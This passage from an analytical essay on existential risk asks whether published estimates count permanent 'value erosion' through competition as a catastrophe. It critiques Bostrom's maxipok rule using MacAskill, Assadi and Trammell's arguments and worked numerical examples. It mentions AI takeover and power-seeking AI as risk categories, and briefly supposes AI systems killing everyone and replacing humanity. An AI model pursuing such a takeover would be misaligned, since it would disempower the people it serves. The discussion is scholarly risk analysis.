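Christiano's own estimates come closest to a separate figure for this kind of loss. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The total has three parts:

- 22 per cent for an AI takeover
- 9 per cent for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war
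- 15 per cent for messing things up in some other way during a period of very fast technological change

The test case would belong to the last part. Christiano's examples include humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Competition could lead to any of these, but so could one government's poor decisions, so the 15 per cent isn't an estimate of value erosion. It also covers only mistakes that become irreversible within the ten years. Christiano warns readers not to treat the numbers as precise.

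His estimates also show how much the choice of question matters. In 2019 he guessed that failure to align AI, narrowly defined, reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and said that he had made the number up. His later figure of 46 per cent also covers wars, dystopias and bad decisions by people whose AI systems work as intended, so the increase does not by itself show that he had become more pessimistic.

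### Which estimates include the test case

In the table below, "yes" means that the test case counts if it becomes irreversible within any time limit shown.

| Estimate | Time limit | Result | Does the test case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: existential disaster | None | At least 25% | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: human extinction | 2100 | 19% (median) | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2016: extremely bad effect of human-level AI | None | 18% (mean), if such AI is built | Unclear: respondents decide what is extremely bad |
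| Researchers' survey, 2017: extremely bad effect of AI | None | 5% (median) | Unclear: same reason |
| Metaculus, 2019: no living humans on Earth | 2100 | 1% (median) | No |
| Ord, 2020: all existential catastrophes | 2120 | 1 in 6 | Yes |
| Ord, 2020: unaligned AI | 2120 | 1 in 10 | Unclear: may cover only AI takeover |
| Ord, 2020: other anthropogenic risks | 2120 | 1 in 50 | Yes, as a dystopia |
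| Ord, 2020: failure to reach something close to the best future | None | 1 in 2 | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 2021: misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | No |
| Bensinger, 2021: drastic loss of value through AI | None | 20% and 30% (medians) | Unclear: depends on the cause |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021: scenarios for AI catastrophe | Assumes a catastrophe | Wide disagreement | Unclear: depends on the cause |
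| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: human extinction | 2100 | 6% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023: extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% to 10% (medians) | Unclear: the humans are powerless but comfortable |
| Christiano, 2023: humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 10 years after powerful AI | 46% | Yes |

The only estimates that clearly include the test case come from three individuals, Bostrom, Ord and Christiano. The surveys and the tournament either exclude it or let respondents decide whether it counts. The AI figures are also several years old, so they are better evidence of what people were asking between 2016 and 2023 than of what AI researchers think in October 2026.

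### No separate figure for value erosion

No one appears to have published a probability for value erosion alone. When Aird updated his database in May 2020, none of its entries covered only the loss of values through competition. Its categories were AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change, natural risks, and a miscellaneous category that included Ord's 1 in 50. Christiano's 15 per cent covers more than value erosion, and Assadi's lower bound of about 10 per cent includes unchosen futures that turn out well.

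Subtracting one source's estimate of extinction from another's estimate of existential catastrophe does not give a reliable probability for the catastrophes that people survive. Subtracting the 2022 tournament experts' 6 per cent for extinction from Ord's 17 per cent for existential catastrophe gives 11 per cent, but subtracting the 2008 survey's 19 per cent gives −2 per cent, which is impossible for a probability.

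The method fails because the numbers come from different people, who had different information and used different time limits. Even if one person supplied both numbers, the remainder would include permanent collapse and dictatorship as well as value erosion. On its *Key concepts* page on existential risk estimates, CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, advises against combining estimates without carefully checking how they might interact. Aird adds that the estimates are probably not independent, since many of the people who made them knew one another's figures.

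### How a question can hide drift

Time limits hide slow changes even when the wording is otherwise broad. To make estimates comparable, Aird converts some of them into risk per century. The philosopher John Leslie, for example, thought in 1996 that the risk of extinction over the next five centuries was at least 30 per cent. At a constant rate, this is

1 − 0.70^(1/5) ≈ 6.9 per cent per century

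A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for asteroids but a poor one for value erosion. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a colonization race will become unstoppable, and that this can happen only in the fifth century from now. The correct estimate for the next hundred years is then zero, even if decisions made now would determine whether the race begins. That estimate would make the problem look irrelevant to the present.

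Dividing risks by cause creates a different problem, because competition can contribute to many disasters without being listed as the cause of any. For example, most forecasters would classify Hendrycks's scenario, in which companies hand power to AI systems, as an AI risk. Adding a row for competition would then count the same disaster twice, unless the row covered only the effects of competition that don't involve a takeover.

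An estimate may also be low partly because its author left out competition. James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05 per cent, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure. Most of that gap probably reflects real disagreement, but Aird notes that Fodor considered only one pathway to catastrophe and set aside others, including competition between powerful AI systems. Rohin Shah's estimate of about 5 per cent also covers only AI that works against humans.

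Respondents' values affect their answers whenever the question includes a phrase such as "extremely bad". Suppose 100 people agree completely about the facts, and each gives extinction a probability of 5 per cent and the test case a probability of 20 per cent. Sixty think the uploads' lives are fine and answer 5 per cent. The other forty think the uploads have lost nearly everything worth having and answer 25 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 13 per cent.

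The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced a similar pattern, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent for the version of the question with a 100-year limit. Ordinary disagreement about AI could easily produce this gap between median and mean, so the gap doesn't show that respondents agreed about the facts. We can't tell from the published figures how much of it comes from what respondents expect and how much from what they value.

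One alternative is to ask what share of the future's possible value humanity will realize. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Database of existential risk estimates*, only a few entries have roughly this form. The question would cover value erosion without naming a cause or date, though each respondent would still answer by their own standard of value.

Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate forecasts from moral judgments would avoid that problem. All 100 people in the example would put the chance of the test case at 20 per cent, and would disagree only about how bad it would be.

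## 2013 to 2026: What the classification changes in setting priorities

Whether a risk estimate includes value erosion matters most to people who use the estimate to decide what to work on. The best-known rule for such decisions is maxipok, which Bostrom set out in his 2013 paper. Under this rule, people should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

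His argument for it depends on how many people could live in the future. On his lowest estimate, an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of at least 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. He thinks altruism is too scarce to use on projects that achieve far less. But he calls maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", since people have other moral aims.

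Maxipok sorts outcomes into only two kinds, so it needs a sharp line between them. Lifting a future from just below the line to just above it counts as much as turning extinction into the best possible future, and improving a future without moving it across the line counts for nothing. This two-way division causes little trouble with extinction, which either happens or doesn't, but value erosion comes in degrees. Competition might remove a tenth, nine tenths, or all of what the future could have been worth.

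*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two.

### Five per cent or forty-three

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attainable value of the future is 100 and humanity has a 5 per cent chance of going extinct. If it survives, there is a 40 per cent chance that competition causes its values to drift permanently, leading to a future worth 10. Otherwise, humanity attains the full 100.

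| Outcome | Probability | Value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Drift | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | 10 | 34.2 |
| Everything attained | 57% | 100 | 0 |

Counting drift as a catastrophe raises total existential risk from 5 per cent to 43 per cent. The expected loss is 39.2 either way, and drift accounts for 87 per cent of it. Someone who followed maxipok and didn't count drift as a catastrophe would work only on the risks that make up the other 13 per cent.

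Eliminating extinction would add only 3.2 to expected value, compared with the full 34.2 from eliminating drift. The gain is limited because 40 per cent of the futures saved from extinction would still drift.

With drift included, maxipok works fairly well here. Preventing one percentage point of extinction raises the chance of an OK outcome by 0.6 points and expected value by 0.64. Preventing one percentage point of drift raises the chance of an OK outcome by 1 point and expected value by 0.90. The rule slightly undervalues preventing extinction because it assigns no value to the drifted future, which is worth 10.

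But the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Suppose a future counts as a catastrophe if it loses at least 90 per cent of attainable value. If the drifted future is worth 11 instead of 10, total existential risk drops from 43 per cent to 5 per cent, although the expected loss falls only from 39.2 to 38.8. On Greaves's definition, expected value in the original example falls from 60.8 to 10, or by 84 per cent, which meets her lower threshold but not her stricter one.

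Maxipok does worst with improvements that don't move a future across the threshold for catastrophe. Suppose the drifted future is worth 20, and a reform could raise that to 35. If a catastrophe means losing 90 per cent of attainable value, neither version is a catastrophe. If it means losing 50 per cent, both are. The reform therefore doesn't change the probability of an OK outcome under either threshold, yet it adds 5.7 to expected value, more than the 3.4 that eliminating extinction would add.

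Priorities also depend on how much anyone can do about each problem. Using the original numbers, if a budget could cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 per cent, it would add 0.32 to expected value. The table shows what the same budget would add if spent on preventing drift instead.

| Chance of drift falls from 40% to | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| 36% | 3.42 |
| 39.6% | 0.34 |
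| 39.96% | 0.03 |

If cutting the risk of drift by a given fraction is ten times harder than cutting the risk of extinction by the same fraction, the two uses of the money are about equally good. If it is a hundred times harder, spending on preventing extinction is far better.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series for the research organization Forethought, that people who care about the long run have focused too much on avoiding catastrophe. He distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, how good the future is if we avoid such a future.

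He thinks the chance of Surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, making survival certain would add 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as making survival certain.

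The comparison doesn't depend on his pessimism about Flourishing. In the invented example, surviving futures are worth 64 on average, and the shortfall among them is still more than ten times as important as extinction.

Competition is only one possible reason for the shortfall. MacAskill thinks that the best futures are a narrow target and that future people probably won't aim for it, so even a society that is wonderful by today's standards might achieve very little of what was possible. A world government with mistaken moral views could lose just as much without any competition, so his 72 per cent is not an estimate of value erosion.

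The series uses "existential catastrophe" narrowly. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100 per cent. They think this matches how people use the term. If "everything attainable" in the example means the best feasible future, the drifted future is worth a hundred times their limit, so it counts as survival without flourishing. Drift would have to destroy nearly all value to count as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise counts evolution that irrevocably erodes "everything of value" as an existential catastrophe.

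They don't count most value drift as existential catastrophe, but they still want people to work on it. This is consistent because they have given up maxipok, the rule that only preventing existential catastrophes matters in setting priorities. The danger is that a reader will adopt their narrow definition but keep maxipok, and so neglect most drift.

MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing extinction may be less valuable than it looks, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing at 1 per cent. Average Flourishing is 10 per cent, but someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95 per cent chance of living in the badly run world, and should expect only 1.9 per cent. The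 argument fits value erosion well, since countries that nearly destroyed one another would probably also struggle to restrain economic competition.

They also expect extinction to attract more attention by default. The US government estimates people's willingness to pay to reduce their risk of death at about $10 million per life, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to improve the use of distant galaxies. This makes work on Flourishing more neglected, but they admit it may also make the work harder, because it is easier to persuade people to act on a fear they already have than to give them a new concern.

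### The critique of maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published on 21 January 2026, is the full version of the argument summarized in *Against Maxipok*. It separates the effect of an action on expected value into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means someone takes the action, and 0 means they waste the resources instead. The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

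MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government lowers expected value by 4, yet anyone who followed maxipok would have to support it.

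They think maxipok would be a good guide if futures clustered around two values, one near zero and one very high, whatever people did. They call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

Any civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, as an object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit. Cultural evolution could also push every surviving civilization towards the same arrangement, perhaps a poor one. MacAskill and Assadi find it hard to believe that evolutionary forces could make a single kind of society inevitable, partly because future people will probably understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them. This is compatible with Assadi's earlier paper, which sounds less optimistic but mainly claims only that nobody should rule out a future decided by competition.

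Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low ceiling. If a hundred billion free and happy people at a time were already close to the best possible future, almost any decent surviving civilization would be close to it too. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a larger hell is always worse, so futures could spread far below zero instead of clustering.

The argument most relevant to drift is that the best use of resources may produce over a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use. If so, even a small shift away from the best values could lose nearly all of that value. But the values most people hold today would probably lose it too, so protecting them from competition would achieve little. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but reply that groups with different values might still divide up space, which could produce a future of middling value.

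Another defense of focusing on catastrophe is that no other change has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this claim would instead support maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. By that rule, it would not be a failure if AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilization, or if any other descendants with changed values replaced us. They also reject the claim itself, because they think some values, institutions or shares of resources could become effectively permanent this century, for example if AI systems enforce a constitution. They consider this at least as likely as extinction.

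### Can a rule of thumb be false?

In the online discussion of MacAskill and Assadi's summary, a commenter objects that a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might actually follow, since it can't be true or false. On this view, showing that better actions exist is not enough, because people also need a practical way to find them.

This is a good reply, and Bostrom's wording supports it, but a rule of thumb also has to be clear enough to apply. In the invented example, two people following maxipok would spend their money on entirely different things if one counted drift as an existential catastrophe and the other did not.

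The same commenter proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lasting changes that could move us away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10 per cent as good. Losses that large would then count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover them. This defends maxipok by adopting the inclusive count. The commenter offers "most" as an intuition, and whether it is right is an empirical and moral question.

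Another reply in the discussion argues that if space were divided among a vast number of groups instead of a few, differences between them would average out. If each of 10,000 territories independently had a 60 per cent chance of developing a good culture, the share that did so would almost certainly fall between 58 and 62 per cent, and the main thing left to influence would be whether humanity got that far. The calculation is correct, but competition would make the chances less independent, since it would push all the territories in the same direction. A policy that weakened competition everywhere might raise the figure from 60 per cent to 70.

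The best reason to keep maxipok may be political. As one commenter observes, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Only the narrow version of the rule has this advantage, because once existential catastrophe includes value erosion, governments have to agree on what is worth preserving before they can agree to prevent its loss.

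### Whether anyone can prevent it

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is roughly as important as securing survival. He has also said that people at Forethought disagree about whether the whole perspective is "totally off-base".

Assadi has a more specific doubt about value erosion. He measures tractability as the probability of erosion if nobody tries to stop it, minus the probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. Erosion is most likely if competition shapes history and leaders' decisions matter little, but in that case a decision to prevent erosion would also matter little.

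Suppose two views of history are equally plausible. On the first, competition decides nearly everything, so drift has a 70 per cent chance and the best effort would reduce that by 1 percentage point. On the second, leaders have more freedom, drift has a 10 per cent chance, and the best effort would reduce that by 5 points. The overall chance of drift is 40 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the best effort would reduce it by an expected 3 points. The first view accounts for 35 of the 40 points but only 0.5 points of the expected reduction, so most of the reduction comes from the view on which drift is unlikely anyway.

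A high probability of value erosion is weak evidence that working on it would be worthwhile. But the work isn't necessarily hopeless, because some measures would change what competition rewards without requiring anyone to defy it, such as cheaper ways to verify treaties or technology that favours defence.

MacAskill and Trammell point out that a single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on AI alignment, whereas many problems of Flourishing need regulation, often international. This is especially true of value erosion, because a country that acts alone often puts itself at a disadvantage.

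### The risk of tyranny

A world government could restrain competition, but Assadi warns that moving towards one would raise the risk of global tyranny. He quotes Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could ban all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. He mentions Hanson's worry that a government without rivals might decay, as firms and legal systems seem to do. Assadi suggests that agreements among several powers may be more promising.

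How much risk of tyranny would be acceptable depends on how likely drift is. In the invented example, a surviving future is worth 64 on average. Suppose a world government would eliminate drift but had a probability *t* of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. It would raise expected value if

100 × (1 − *t*) > 64

or in other words if *t* was below 36 per cent. If it only halved the chance of drift, the limit would be about 22 per cent. If drift had just a 5 per cent chance to begin with, a world government that eliminated it would be worth having only if *t* was below 4.5 per cent.

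Here the classification could reverse a decision. A follower of maxipok who counted tyranny as an existential catastrophe but not drift would reject this world government even if *t* was 1 per cent, unless it also reduced some other risk. One who counted both would accept it for any *t* up to 40 per cent. The second answer is much closer to the correct 36 per cent, but it means accepting a large chance of permanent tyranny based on a made-up figure for drift. Since nobody has a reliable figure, Assadi's advice to think very carefully before promoting a world government seems right.

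To make permanent outcomes better, MacAskill and Assadi suggest the opposite policy of distributing power over advanced AI so that no country or company predominates. This protects against tyranny, but it also preserves the rivalry that drives value erosion. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson complains that the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralized competition might make the fittest values the most common. Policies meant to prevent one of these outcomes can easily make the other more likely.

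### Leaving it to later generations

If value erosion is slow, it may be better to leave it to later people who know more. MacAskill and Trammell accept much of this reasoning for problems that will arise late in a period of rapid AI progress, such as the governance of deep space. By then AI systems will be doing more of the work, and anything people do now is more likely to prove irrelevant or have unexpected effects. They think the value of early work should often be discounted heavily for this reason, but that it can remain very high even after a discount of 90 per cent. In the earlier table, that discount would reduce a gain of 3.42 to 0.34, still slightly more than the 0.32 from preventing extinction.

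Bostrom argued in 2002 that an early choice, such as starting a race to colonize space, might be impossible to undo, which is a reason not to wait. Suppose people today could reduce the chance of drift by 1 percentage point, while a later generation could reduce it by 20 points if it was still able to act. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be, the expected reduction from later action is 10 points, much more than people today could achieve by working on drift directly. But if people today could raise that 50 per cent to 60, they would add 2 points to the expected reduction, twice as much as from direct work.

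That favours postponing irreversible choices rather than trying to decide now which values are right. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming or settling resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society with very low existential risk that keeps many futures open and makes its major decisions thoughtfully.

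A ban of this kind would help against Bostrom's colonization race, but less against competition that changes people's values on Earth while they wait. Rivals would also have to trust one another, though agreeing to wait should be easier than agreeing on who gets which stars.
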